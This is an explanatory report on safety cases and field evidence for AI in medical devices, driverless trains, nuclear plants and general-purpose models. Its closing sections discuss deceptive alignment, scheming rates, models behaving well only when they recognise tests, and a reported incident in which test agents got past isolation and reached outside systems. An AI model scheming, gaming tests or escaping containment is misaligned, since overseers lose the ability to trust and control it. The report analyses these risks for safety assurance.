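The best-known study of AI devices after authorisation is *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025). It matched 950 devices with the FDA's recall database in November 2024. Companies had recalled 60 of them, some more than once, for a total of 182 recalls. Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of these. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for 510(k) devices in general.

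Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for the type of company, the year of clearance and the medical specialty. Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds of a recall. These companies made 53% of the devices but almost 99% of the recalled units. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may pressure such companies to launch early. The companies may also sell more units and so discover more faults. Separating the two explanations would require data on how much the devices are used. A spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the agency was "not able to confirm" the study's numbers.

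*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a later study that followed 903 devices to August 2024, suggests a weaker link between clinical evidence and recalls. Companies recalled 7.8% of devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one, but most of this difference disappeared after adjustment for other features of the devices. For a typical radiology product that combines software with equipment, the estimated chance of recall within a year is 4.9% without a clinical study (uncertainty range 1.6% to 16.8%) and 3.7% with one (1.2% to 12.7%). These ranges are so wide that the true difference could be large, zero or in the other direction.

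| Study | Devices | Recalled | Other main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 691 | 40 (5.8%) | Software problems caused 75% of 113 recalls |
| Lee and colleagues | 950 | 60 (6.3%) | Higher odds of recall without clinical validation |
| Ren and colleagues | 903 | 43 (4.8%) | Higher risk for products that include equipment |

Whether a product included physical equipment predicted recalls much better. Companies recalled 12.1% of products that combined software with equipment, but only 2.1% of standalone software products. Lin and colleagues give examples of recalls caused by equipment faults, including a cracked probe handle, a weak battery and lubricating grease that left marks on head scans.

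Even most of the software recalls do not look like errors by a learned model. They involved faults such as flipped images, lost data and scanners that were slow to start, all of which conventional programming can cause. One exception was a device whose low sensitivity delayed diagnosis, as one would expect from a poor detector. Four devices accounted for nearly half of the 113 recalls. The recall rate therefore measures how often companies correct products that contain AI, and is a poor guide to how often the AI is wrong.

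### Why incident reports rarely identify a model error

Manufacturers, importers and hospitals must report deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions to the FDA, which keeps the reports in a database called MAUDE. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, linked 943 reports from 2010–2023 to a set of 823 AI devices. Two kinds of product, a laboratory system that identifies microbes and a home blood-glucose monitor, accounted for 63% of the reports.

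None of the 943 reports gave the location of the event, and about a third gave no date. The event categories can also mislead. Two reports recorded a death, but in one the caller said the death was unrelated to the device, and in the other nothing indicated that the device was involved. In another case, a patient received a false negative result from a heart analysis and later had serious chest pain. The company classified the event as an injury, then investigated and attributed the error to a human analyst, not the software.

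Better forms would not solve the whole problem, because one patient's result often cannot show that a model is wrong. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that estimates an 80% chance of disease for a patient who turns out to be healthy. This is not a malfunction, since one in five patients given that estimate should be healthy. But if the device gives the same estimate to 100 patients and only 30 are ill, it is badly wrong. Someone has to compare the estimates with the diagnoses for the whole group to detect this error, and no individual report contains that comparison.

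Some failures never lead to a report. Doctors who find a tool useless may ignore it. The reporting system also has no category for a model that becomes less accurate as a hospital's patient population gradually changes.

The reports also lack figures on how much each device is used. The glucose monitor had 275 reports, perhaps because it has many users or because its maker reports diligently. A remote patient monitoring system had only two, but both described a failure to send emergency alerts to the right people, which could kill someone.

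When a maker adds AI to an existing device, comparing reports from before and after the change is not enough to establish whether the AI caused harm. *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* describes a navigation system for sinus surgery that had been on sale for about three years when its maker added machine learning in 2021. Until then, the FDA had received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury, and it has received further reports since. Attributing injuries to the model would require investigating each one and counting the operations performed before and after the change.

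*From model failure to system harm* cites an analysis of 266 incident reports, of which 16% described actual harm and 4% near misses. These percentages are shares of reports, so they don't measure how risky a device is for a patient. The review found no single estimate of AI-related harm in medicine that accounts for the amount of use.

Incident reports may not give warning of a recall. Ren and colleagues searched MAUDE and the safety notices that regulators had published in 18 European countries, and found nothing in either source for 22 of the 43 recalled devices. Their search may have missed reports filed under other names, but a regulator relying on these databases would probably not have learned of many of the problems.

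### The Epic sepsis model

Researchers know much more about the Epic Sepsis Model, because several hospitals have compared its predictions with what happened to all their patients. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The model scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes.

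*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospitalisations in Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. The model's area under the curve (AUC), which measures how well it ranks patients by risk, was 0.63, where random ranking would score 0.5. Epic's fact sheet gave an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, according to *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* (Becker's Hospital Review).

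Epic and the Michigan researchers partly measured different things. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes. One of the researchers said in Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that billing codes are imprecise and do not capture what matters to doctors and patients. The researchers also ignored alerts that came after a doctor had intervened. This matters because the model used antibiotics as a predictor. A patient receiving antibiotics is more likely to have sepsis, but the doctor who prescribed them already suspects an infection and gains little from the alert.

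Tests elsewhere gave very different results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. TechTarget reports that a review of outside tests of Epic's tools put the sepsis model's average at 0.65.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, this version uses a clinical definition of sepsis instead of billing codes, and each hospital trains it on its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems that had begun to use it.

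| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alert threshold that catches 60% of the cases studied | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged visits that led to sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the study | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

The new version did better than the old one at every site. On the same visits, the old version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. Epic had told the researchers that its own tests of the new version gave 0.83 to 0.86, and this time the outside results were similar or better. This is useful prospective evidence because the hospitals treated these patients after the model was in place.

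The last row of the table matters because the study left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis within an hour of their first evaluation and had no blood count by then. Epic advises against using the model's scores for these patients. Excluding them is fair when judging the scores, but they also had sepsis, so in Michigan, catching 60% of the remaining 69.9% of cases means catching about 42% of all cases.

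An improved model also helps only the hospitals that install it. In August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

Babic and colleagues report that a federal health technology office has finalised a rule requiring "model cards", similar to nutrition labels on food, for predictive tools in certified health software. Hospitals could have learned from such a card how Epic defined sepsis, but not how well the model would work on their own patients.

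### Why results differ between hospitals

Hospitals can't safely copy alert thresholds from one another. At Emory, alerting at a score of 37 catches 60% of the cases studied. In Michigan, the threshold has to be 14 to catch the same share, so Emory's setting would miss many more patients there.

Patient mix also affects how often an alert is correct. If a model catches 60% of sepsis cases and wrongly flags 12% of other patients, about one flagged patient in four has sepsis when 6.4% of all patients develop it. When only 1.8% do, the figure drops to about one in 12, even though the model's error rates are the same. MetroHealth avoided this drop because its version wrongly flagged only 4% of patients without sepsis.

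A hospital's daily routine also affects how useful the model is. The model's first scores depend on a blood count, so a hospital with a slow laboratory may get no usable score for its sickest new arrivals. An alert is also less useful if staff would soon have noticed the illness themselves. Among patients whom the model correctly flagged, the median alert came before the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis, by 1.4 hours at Emory and 7.1 hours in Michigan.

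Too many alerts can waste staff time. Wong and colleagues calculate that staff would have to check 24 to 69 high scores to find one patient who developed sepsis within the next four hours. They recommend that each hospital test the model locally and silence repeated alerts. Training the model on local data is similar to AMLAS's emphasis on relevant data, but it does not replace local testing, since all four sites had trained the model on their own patients and still got different results.

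The study measured how well the model predicted sepsis. It had no comparable group of patients treated without alerts, so it does not show that the alerts saved lives. A randomised trial could compare deaths with and without alerts, and it would also capture how staff respond to the alerts.

### Proposals for better field evidence

Babic and colleagues want manufacturers to report quarterly on device performance and on significant changes to training data or conditions of use. Such reports would reveal gradual declines in performance better than MAUDE does, but a manufacturer can report only the changes it looks for. Lee and colleagues suggest clearances that expire unless the company supplies confirmatory data. This would give companies a much stronger reason to collect evidence, though hospitals would need a plan for devices that lost clearance while in use.

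Hospitals can monitor AI errors more easily than driverless-car companies can, because hospital records often contain both the model's score and the patient's later diagnosis. Staff can count correct and incorrect predictions without waiting for anyone to report an accident. Errors are harder to count when the software wrongly clears a scan, because the disease may be diagnosed years later or at another hospital.

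AI devices have reached stage 4 of the scale because the FDA reviews and authorises them before sale, although for most devices the review rests on similarity to an earlier product. The recall and incident data do not meet stage 5 because nobody has recorded how often people used the devices. Outsiders have run the kind of test that stage 5 requires on the Epic model, comparing the developer's figures with results from a known number of patients. However, those figures were for accuracy, and the published studies do not test any safety case's prediction of how often the model's errors would harm someone.

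## Driverless trains and nuclear plants

Unlike hospitals, which use many AI devices but keep poor records of the harm they cause, railways and nuclear plants have strict approval requirements and very little AI use to record. Engineers in both industries were writing safety cases long before machine learning was introduced, but neither industry has published much operating experience with safety-critical learned components.

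In *Partnerspezifischer Schlussbericht*, a report by the assessment company TÜV Rheinland InterTraffic, Röhrig (2025) reports knowing of no system that fully takes over a train driver's task of detecting obstacles. British regulators quoted in World Nuclear News' *UK regulators consider application of AI in nuclear sector* see substantial investment in AI but "limited established relevant good practice" for regulating it. Some nuclear plants may use AI without publishing the results, so outsiders can't learn from them.

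Driverless metros have run since the 1980s and now operate all over the world. According to *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), they contain no machine learning, and engineers have certified them from end to end. They also run on closed networks. On an open line, someone has to watch for fallen trees, stranded cars and people on the track, and automating that task now seems to need machine learning. The metros' record is therefore good evidence for conventional train control, but it provides almost no support for a learned obstacle detector.

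### Siemens's driverless regional train

From January 2022 to March 2025, Siemens led safe.trAIn, a German government-funded project in which 16 organisations designed a driverless regional train and wrote an example safety case for it. The train has to detect people on the track to avoid hitting them, and heavy obstacles because a collision could injure its passengers. Cameras and lidar feed several detectors, some based on machine learning and some conventional. Another machine-learning component marks which parts of the image show track, so that the system can work out whether an object is in the way.

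The project aimed for a system that was as good as a driver overall. In the conference talk *safe.trAIn*, Zeller (2025) translates this into missing no more than 1% of obstacles. Regional trains rarely meet obstacles, so the team set the limit per encounter rather than per hour. To show with 95% confidence that the system meets this limit, the team would need it to detect the obstacle in 299 encounters in a row. That is far less testing than the hundreds of millions of miles needed for cars, but the encounters must resemble those on a real line. The team planned to measure the miss rate on a chosen set of scenarios, where a good average could again hide repeated misses of one kind, such as people crouching in the dark.

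Röhrig reports that the railway standards for the whole train, such as EN 50126 and EN 50129, apply unchanged when a component uses AI. The difficulty is EN 50716, the railway software standard. Zeller and Schnitzer (2025), in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*, say that it describes the challenges of AI only in the abstract. Röhrig points to a table in the standard that marks AI as "not recommended" for all four safety integrity levels. A company may still use AI if it justifies the choice for its application, but it would fail to meet many of the standard's other requirements. It could borrow measures from elsewhere, such as the automotive specification ISO/PAS 8800, but would then have to prove that they work well enough for the required safety integrity level.

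Zeller and Schnitzer base their argument on 22 "AI safety concerns", features of AI that could undermine conventional assurance, such as inaccurate labels, overfitting and lack of robustness. The safety case has to show that the team has dealt with each one. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates the method on the component that finds the track.

To address lack of robustness, for example, the team first breaks the concern down into goals for its particular train, because a regional train must cope with fog and heavy rain, which hardly matter to a vehicle inside a factory. It then sets a testable requirement, such as detecting 98% of people in thick fog. Finally, it applies tests and remedies at the appropriate stage of development. Zeller and Schnitzer admit that setting the threshold is difficult, because nobody may know how much a shortfall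 on one concern affects the safety of the train. They leave the decision to the judgement of a mixed team of specialists. Teams using AMLAS face the same problem when they have to justify a required score.

The list has an advantage over AMLAS, which does not presume any particular weaknesses of AI, because a reviewer can at least go through the list's 22 concerns one by one. Zeller and Schnitzer say that SMIRK's safety argument is huge even for its narrow operational design domain, and that it is unclear whether the argument is complete. They acknowledge that the list may be incomplete too.

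For 17 of the concerns, Zeller and Schnitzer name existing methods, tests or documents that could deal with them. They set aside one, concept drift, on the grounds that people and other obstacles will not change much during a train's lifetime. The project could not show that it had dealt with the other four:

| Concern | What was missing |
|---|---|
| Differences between synthetic and real data | A convincing way to show that the differences do not matter |
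| Unreliability in rare or extreme situations | Methods to find these situations, and a reliable monitor for unfamiliar ones |
| Uncertainty in the model and its surroundings | The project did not address it |
| Gradual change in the data during operation | Methods exist, but the project had not applied them to this train |

The first of these gaps weakens much of the other evidence, because the project relied heavily on simulation. It tested components with recorded and synthetic data, and it designed and validated the driverless system in what it called a virtual test field. Zeller's test plan excludes the system test of the train's controls. Zeller and Schnitzer suggest gathering operational evidence on test tracks or by running the AI in the background on ordinary trains, but they report no results from either.

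### The assessor's verdict

TÜV Rheinland InterTraffic reviewed the example safety case near the end of the project. Röhrig reports that the system did not detect obstacles well enough for its intended use in first tests, and that the safety case was in many respects not yet convincing. The project had not justified its thresholds persuasively or shown that its tests were large and representative enough. It had used heat maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced a network's answer, but interpreting them was largely subjective. It also had not examined whether the software tools used to build the models could introduce errors.

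The developers' account is more favourable than Röhrig's. In the talk, Zeller presents redundancy, with different sensors and different kinds of detector, as one of five pillars of the safety case. Röhrig writes that the project considered this redundancy but did not concretely implement it, and that it was unclear whether combining the components improved overall performance. Someone who heard only the talk would not know this, which is a strong argument for publishing assessors' reports.

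Röhrig also describes an addition to the standard railway safety report, which the project called "Section 2½". It covers dangerous malfunctions that tests have found but engineers could not fix. Engineers can normally find and correct faulty code in conventional software, but retraining a neural network to remove one error may cause others. An assessor may therefore have to decide whether a known fault is acceptable. Röhrig expects assessment to depend less on checking conformity with rules and more on the expertise of individual assessors.

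TÜV Rheinland was a partner in the project and led the work on what the safety case had to show, so it was not fully independent. If anything, its involvement makes its criticism more credible. Röhrig still considers the general approach promising but says it needs to be applied more thoroughly and precisely. The method has reached stage 2 of the scale. An assessor examined the result, as stage 4 requires, but the train was a research system, and no regulator had to decide whether to let it run.

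### What the nuclear regulators have studied

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) commissioned the consultancy Adelard to examine how it could regulate AI. The final version of Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) is dated 4 March. It describes possible uses that range from language models that summarise plant data to robots that clean up old sites, and it classifies AI by how much it can do without a person:

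| Level | Role of the AI | A main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Supplies information for an operator to interpret | The operator may not notice that something important is missing |
| Advice | Suggests actions that a person must accept | The person may give the advice too much or too little weight |
| Limited control | Takes simple actions within set limits | The operator must notice an error in time to intervene |
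| Full autonomy | Plans and carries out actions that affect several systems | Nobody can foresee everything it might do |

The danger an AI system poses depends on the consequences of its failure as well as its autonomy. A tool that advises on cracks in a reactor component has less autonomy than a robot that sweeps a storeroom, but its mistakes could be far worse. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*, a paper that the British, American and Canadian regulators published together in September 2024, covers both factors, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK regulators issue nuclear AI guidelines*.

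CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC (2024) covers five topics, according to a briefing by WINS (2024): existing safety and security engineering, human and organisational factors, the place of AI in a plant's systems, management throughout the AI's life, and documentation. The paper offers principles for developers, operators and regulators to consider. It states that it contains neither requirements nor guidance, so a company cannot comply with it as it could with a standard.

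Adelard's study explains why a standard would be hard to write. British nuclear regulators expect a two-part safety case for computer-based systems. The developers must show excellent practice at every step, and independent specialists must then examine the finished system thoroughly. Machine learning weakens both parts. Developers have little settled good practice to follow, and following it would not remove faults as reliably as it does in conventional software. Specialists can do little with a trained model except test it from the outside, and it may perform badly on an input that lies between two it handled well.

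Adelard concludes that an AI component cannot currently match the reliability of conventional software, and that the difficulties are "effectively insurmountable" with today's technology for all but the simplest applications. It also concludes that assuring systems that keep learning during operation is probably infeasible in most cases.

British operators must reduce risks as low as reasonably practicable, so they may still be able to justify an unreliable AI component if it lowers the total risk. For example, a robot that sometimes gets stuck could be worth using if it keeps people out of a highly radioactive room. Adelard therefore wants the safety case to cover the whole system, including the operators, procedures and monitors around the AI. It also warns against adding a person merely to take the blame when the AI fails. A supervisor helps only if they can recognise an error and have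 time to correct it.

Much of the research that Adelard proposes is at an early stage. Adelard recommends that ONR survey the uses of AI that companies want. It wants researchers to turn general principles into claims, find out where the evidence for them is lacking, and work out what counts as a failure when nobody can specify the right answer for every input. It also recommends trying assurance frameworks on systems in which AI has at most limited control before anyone attempts full autonomy. ONR's *Artificial intelligence (AI)*, which introduces the study and a companion route map, refers to the "low level of maturity" of AI technologies and says that progress depends on research well beyond the nuclear industry.

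Regulators have meanwhile practised on hypothetical cases. ONR and Environment Agency's *Regulators’ Pioneer Fund (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology)* describes a pilot that used a mock safety, security and environment case. One of its applications was AI for assessing structural integrity. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) reports that an international group did something similar for AI that monitors a plant in real time. In May 2026, ONR (2026) published the results of a seven-month exercise on computer vision and data classification. Such exercises can show regulators and companies where they disagree before anyone spends money on a product. But a mock case doesn't test safety claims against a real plant, so this work is at stage 1 of the scale.

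### Running AI without authority

In both industries, assessors have good reason to ask for operating experience that a system can't gain until they accept it. Röhrig doubts that error rates measured in limited tests will hold in real operation, but in the process that safe.trAIn designed, a train enters service only after an independent assessor has accepted its safety case. Conservative Bayesian inference can reduce the amount of operating experience needed, but only if the assessor already has good grounds for confidence.

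One solution is shadow mode, in which the AI receives real inputs and records what it would have done, while the existing system or a person stays in control. Siemens has installed obstacle detection on a Berlin S-Bahn train in daily service. According to RailMarket's *Siemens Mobility*, it records in the background without drivers or passengers noticing. The test is meant to show how the sensors cope with rain, fog, snow and dirt, and to help reduce false alarms (SecurityInformed). Deutsche Bahn is testing another system on a converted Stuttgart S-Bahn train with a driver at the controls. Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *Equipping an Electric Multiple Unit with a Sensor-Based Obstacle Detection System* (2026) explains that the conversion did not affect the train's existing authorisation, so the detector can run passively on the public network.

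Shadow mode is good at measuring false alarms, because every kilometre of empty track is a test. Missed obstacles take much longer to count. If each train met a person or heavy obstacle once every two years, a fleet of 50 would take about 12 years to collect the 299 encounters needed to test the 1% target, and the software would have to stay the same throughout. In a nuclear plant, a monitor for a rare fault might run for decades without the fault occurring.

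Measuring the AI's miss rate also requires an accurate record of what was on the track. If the log includes only obstacles that the driver noticed, it omits those that both the driver and the AI missed. For example, the driver might miss ten of 1,000 obstacles and the AI 20, including eight of the driver's ten. The log would then show 12 AI misses in 990 encounters, or 1.2%, although the AI's true miss rate is 2%. Fog and darkness make shared misses likely. Analysts can reduce the error by checking the recordings themselves, but this is expensive.

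Some hazards arise only when the AI is in control. The Cruise car dragged a pedestrian because its software pulled the car over after the collision. Had the software been running in shadow mode, a human driver would probably have kept the car stopped, and the log might have recorded the mistaken plan but not its consequences. Running a detector passively on a train likewise does not test whether its command reaches the brakes in time.

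Shadow mode also does not show how people change when they start to rely on a tool. Suppose an inspector finds 90 of 100 cracks in a set of pipes, and an AI tool would catch half of those the inspector misses. In shadow mode, the tool appears to raise the total to 95. If the inspector becomes less careful once the tool is in use and finds only 70, the total falls to 85, which is fewer than the inspector found alone. The tool's accuracy has not changed, so a shadow trial could not have predicted this.

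### Starting with low-consequence tasks

The other approach is to give the system real authority over a task where mistakes do less harm. AutomatedTrain, a German project whose partners include Siemens and Deutsche Bahn, automates the movement of trains between depots and stations. According to Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *AutomatedTrain* (2025), these trips involve no passengers, no level crossings, and a top speed of 40 km/h. The signalling system guards against collisions with other trains. After an automatic stop, the train does not restart by itself, because a person can currently judge the situation more quickly and reliably.

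The project also avoids AI in its safety functions, partly to simplify approval. Its detector treats every object on the track the same way, whether it is a person or a shopping trolley. Stopping for harmless objects is a nuisance in a depot, but it could make a busy passenger line unworkable. Siemens' *AutomatedTrain showcases the future of driverless rail travel* reports successful driverless runs from a depot to a starting station and says they show that fully automated driving is feasible in open rail systems. The runs show this only for that restricted task, and they provide no operating experience with a learned safety function. The project is also collecting data for future AI functions, and these data may be more useful to machine learning than the runs.

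A later project, RemODtrAIn, does use AI in the depot. Its obstacle detector will support a person who controls a high-speed train remotely, according to DLR's *RemODtrAIn project launch*. In nuclear plants, Adelard sees better prospects for AI in design and maintenance, where engineers may be able to check its output before anyone acts on it.

Experience with easy tasks does not automatically carry over to hard ones. With the same braking force, a train travelling at 120 km/h needs nine times the stopping distance of one at 40 km/h, so its detector must recognise objects much further away. Years of safe depot runs would be little evidence that it can. Depot runs can also be dangerous, since a train moving at 40 km/h can kill a worker on the track.

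Low stakes can also lead to poor records. If a document search tool overlooks a page and the engineer finds it another way, nobody may report the error. The plant would then have a long history of apparently successful use but no reliable error rate. Managers might use that history to justify giving the tool a more important job, although Adelard warns against extending AI to uses its assurance doesn't cover.

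A detector that had done well in both shadow mode and depot trials would still never have controlled a train at full speed on an open line. In shadow mode it runs in realistic conditions without controlling the train, and the depot trials that do give it control are much easier. The first passenger service would therefore be partly an experiment, which is a reason to begin with few trains and add more only as the evidence grows.

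## General-purpose AI models

General-purpose AI models, such as the language models behind ChatGPT, accept any instruction that a person can put into words, whereas an obstacle detector on a train performs one task. Many companies build products on the same model, which can also search files, run programs and send messages when they connect it to tools. Most of the frameworks described so far assume that engineers know a component's task before they assess it, and AMLAS mainly covers models that learned from labelled examples.

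### A language model in the control room

*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) divides traditional safety engineering into eight steps. The first five establish what a system must do to be safe, and the other three cover specification, verification and the safety case. Specification and verification are as difficult for a general-purpose model as for a pedestrian detector. The developer also struggles with the first five steps, because it does not know where customers will use the model.

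The middle column below gives Bloomfield and Rushby's examples from aviation. The last column is an attempt to apply the same steps to a hypothetical nuclear plant where a language model would advise control-room staff when an alarm sounds.

| Step | Aircraft | Control-room assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Describe the environment | The aircraft, the weather, and the sensors and how they fail | The plant, its manuals and logs, and staff who may ask anything in any wording |
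| 2. State what the system must do | Hold altitude within a set range | Give useful advice, which nobody can define for every question |
| 3. Find the hazards | The nose pitches down without a command | Staff follow wrong, incomplete or outdated advice |
| 4. Set safety requirements | No single fault may cause a catastrophe | A limit on dangerous answers, once someone has defined them |
| 5. Check that the requirements cover every hazard | A new fire suppression system may add hazards of its own | Possible only for questions the team has thought of |

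The team could limit the assistant's documented use to alarms from one cooling circuit, but an operator could still ask whether a pump repair can wait until Monday, and the model would probably answer. A pedestrian-braking system used outside its operational design domain can still only brake or fail to brake, whereas the assistant can make many more kinds of mistakes, such as inventing a reading or giving the right procedure for the wrong pump. If the assistant can also change alarm settings, the team has to consider the harm its actions might cause as well as the risk that its answers might mislead staff.

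The task becomes manageable if the team gives up most of the model's generality. Suppose the model may only choose one of 200 approved procedures, and ordinary software displays the original text. The team can list the wrong choices and work out what each would cause. A simple guard can confirm that the chosen procedure exists, but not that it fits the alarm. Bloomfield and Rushby also describe how nuclear plants set limits on pressure, temperature and flow, which engineers can enforce without detailed sensing of the reactor core. A protection system that enforces such limits could shut the reactor down whatever the assistant had advised, so the safety case could rest mainly on equipment that contains no AI.

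Testing would still be slow. By the 3/p rule, showing that the model makes at most one dangerous choice in 10,000 alarms requires about 30,000 alarms with no dangerous choices, which would take 600 days at 50 alarms a day. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that suppliers may change a model without the system owner's control. If the supplier changed the model every 90 days, each version would advise on at most 4,500 alarms.

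### Proposals since 2024

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers of the most capable models should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. Its definition of a developer excludes companies that build products on someone else's model. A plant's engineers who build on such a model would therefore be excluded, although they are the people who know the alarms and the reactor.

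According to Feakins and colleagues, much of the later work builds on this proposal and on another by Clymer and colleagues, which focuses on catastrophes that cause thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute then produced outline arguments. An inability argument is that a model cannot carry out, say, a serious cyberattack because it fails at tasks the attack would require. This can be convincing for a weak model, but it no longer holds once a new version passes the tests. A control argument is that safeguards would contain the model even if it tried to cause harm.

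The 2026 templates by Lee and colleagues, most of whom work at the Australian research agency CSIRO, are meant to make safety arguments reusable. They sort claims, arguments and evidence into types, so that different organisations can mean the same thing by a "robustness claim". Four ready-made patterns cover capabilities that developers discover only through testing, comparisons where nobody knows the right answer, updates to a model, and decisions about whether a risk is below a threshold.

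The comparison pattern might support a claim that control room staff make no more mistakes with the assistant than without it. That requires measuring their mistakes without it, and Lee and colleagues note that the human or automated systems used as a baseline often were never formally certified. Even if the error rate stayed the same, the errors could become more dangerous. Lee and colleagues' case study is an AI system that evaluates government tenders, where mistakes are far less likely to be fatal than in a control room.

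### From claim to evidence

Feakins and colleagues present a worked argument in Goal Structuring Notation. Its top claim is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. They support this claim by examining two hazardous events, including "deceptive alignment", where a model appears to share its developers' aims but pursues others. They argue that developers control this event through measures taken during development, at deployment and afterwards, and cite published research as evidence for each measure.

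In one study, OpenAI and Apollo Research trained models to reason about safety rules before acting. They reported that scheming, the covert pursuit of other aims, fell from over 10% to under 1%. A 1% rate would still mean 10,000 cases in a million tasks.

The premise with the least support is that a model behaves in use as it does in tests. A deceptive model might behave well whenever it recognised a test. Suppose a reviewer is 90% confident that a model is not deceptive, and the model then passes 300 independent tests that an honest model would always pass. If each test had a 1% chance of exposing a deceptive model, such a model would pass all 300 only 4.9% of the time. The reviewer's confidence should then rise to

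0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.049) ≈ 99.5%

However, if a deceptive model recognises every test, it also passes every time, so the reviewer's confidence should stay at 90%, even after another 3,000 tests of the same kind. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend checking whether any evidence also supports the opposite claim, as these test results do.

### Objections from safety engineers

Bloomfield and Rushby stress that critical uses need confidence orders of magnitude higher than everyday ones. An assistant that gives one dangerous answer in 1,000 may be good enough for drafting emails, but in a control room that asks it 50 questions a day, it would give one every 20 days on average. Reducing that to one every 50 years would require a rate of dangerous answers about 900 times lower. They argue that engineers cannot achieve such a change by trying harder with everyday methods, and need different ways of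 developing and justifying the system.

In their view, testing a model from the outside gives very low confidence, even when testers deliberately try to provoke bad behaviour. They wrote in 2024 that the company and national frameworks they had examined did not mention guards or other components that compensate for a weak component, and that developers instead adjusted the model itself, which "resembles the fox guarding the henhouse". They made an exception for a research proposal called "guaranteed safe" AI, but found that it addressed only three of the eight steps.

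Their account of aviation suggests that the gap is wider. They attribute the failures of modern aircraft to inadequate safety requirements, and none to checking the software against those requirements. Aircraft engineers therefore have the most trouble with setting adequate safety requirements, which is also the step that developers of general-purpose models are least able to carry out. David Robinson, a former OpenAI safety employee, argues that AI companies work with far less redundancy and rigour than the nuclear power and aviation industries, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*.

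Feakins and colleagues argue that AI developers have adopted the term "safety case" without adopting enough of the practice. Most proposals justify the release of a finished model by showing that tests found no dangerous behaviour. Aerospace companies also test, but they rely on engineering decisions made throughout development to reduce the chance of harm. Feakins and colleagues criticise one template because it gives evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack but does not explain why that evidence is sufficient.

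Proponents reply that established methods cannot be applied unchanged. Lee and colleagues point out that traditional safety cases assume fixed specifications and known ways of failing, whereas developers discover many of a model's capabilities after training it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that the complexity emerging at each new level of capability makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, and calls safety cases an "aspirational north star". These replies explain why strong evidence is scarce, but using a model in a control room would still require it.

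The remedy that Feakins and colleagues propose is also limited, because records of careful training decisions help only if someone knows which decisions prevent deception. Feakins and colleagues cite Hilton and colleagues, whose list of open questions includes how much current training encourages deception.

### OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident

Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’* reports that in July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, hundreds of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that act through tools) reached real systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The test had relied on isolation to keep the agents away from such systems. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes that the company should not rely on isolation alone. The incident is therefore field evidence against assuming, as a safety case for such a test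 might have, that isolation is enough.

In August, OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it gathered more evidence of alignment, meaning that the model acts as its developers intend (Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026)). On 28 September, OpenAI wrote that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run", and that this documentation would ideally amount to a safety case.

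The guidelines call for reviews of training data, stronger containment, live monitoring and tracking of whether models recognise tests. The last of these is directly relevant to the weak premise above. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, should review each safety case, and that any of them should be able to veto the run. Staff should also set out in advance how a run might go wrong. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi thinks full implementation of the guidelines would be a great improvement but would still not amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI.

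The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that OpenAI's guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the model's later use inside or outside the company. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers risks from deployed models, using the definitions of risk in California and EU rules. A plant operator using such a model would still have to analyse the plant's own hazards.

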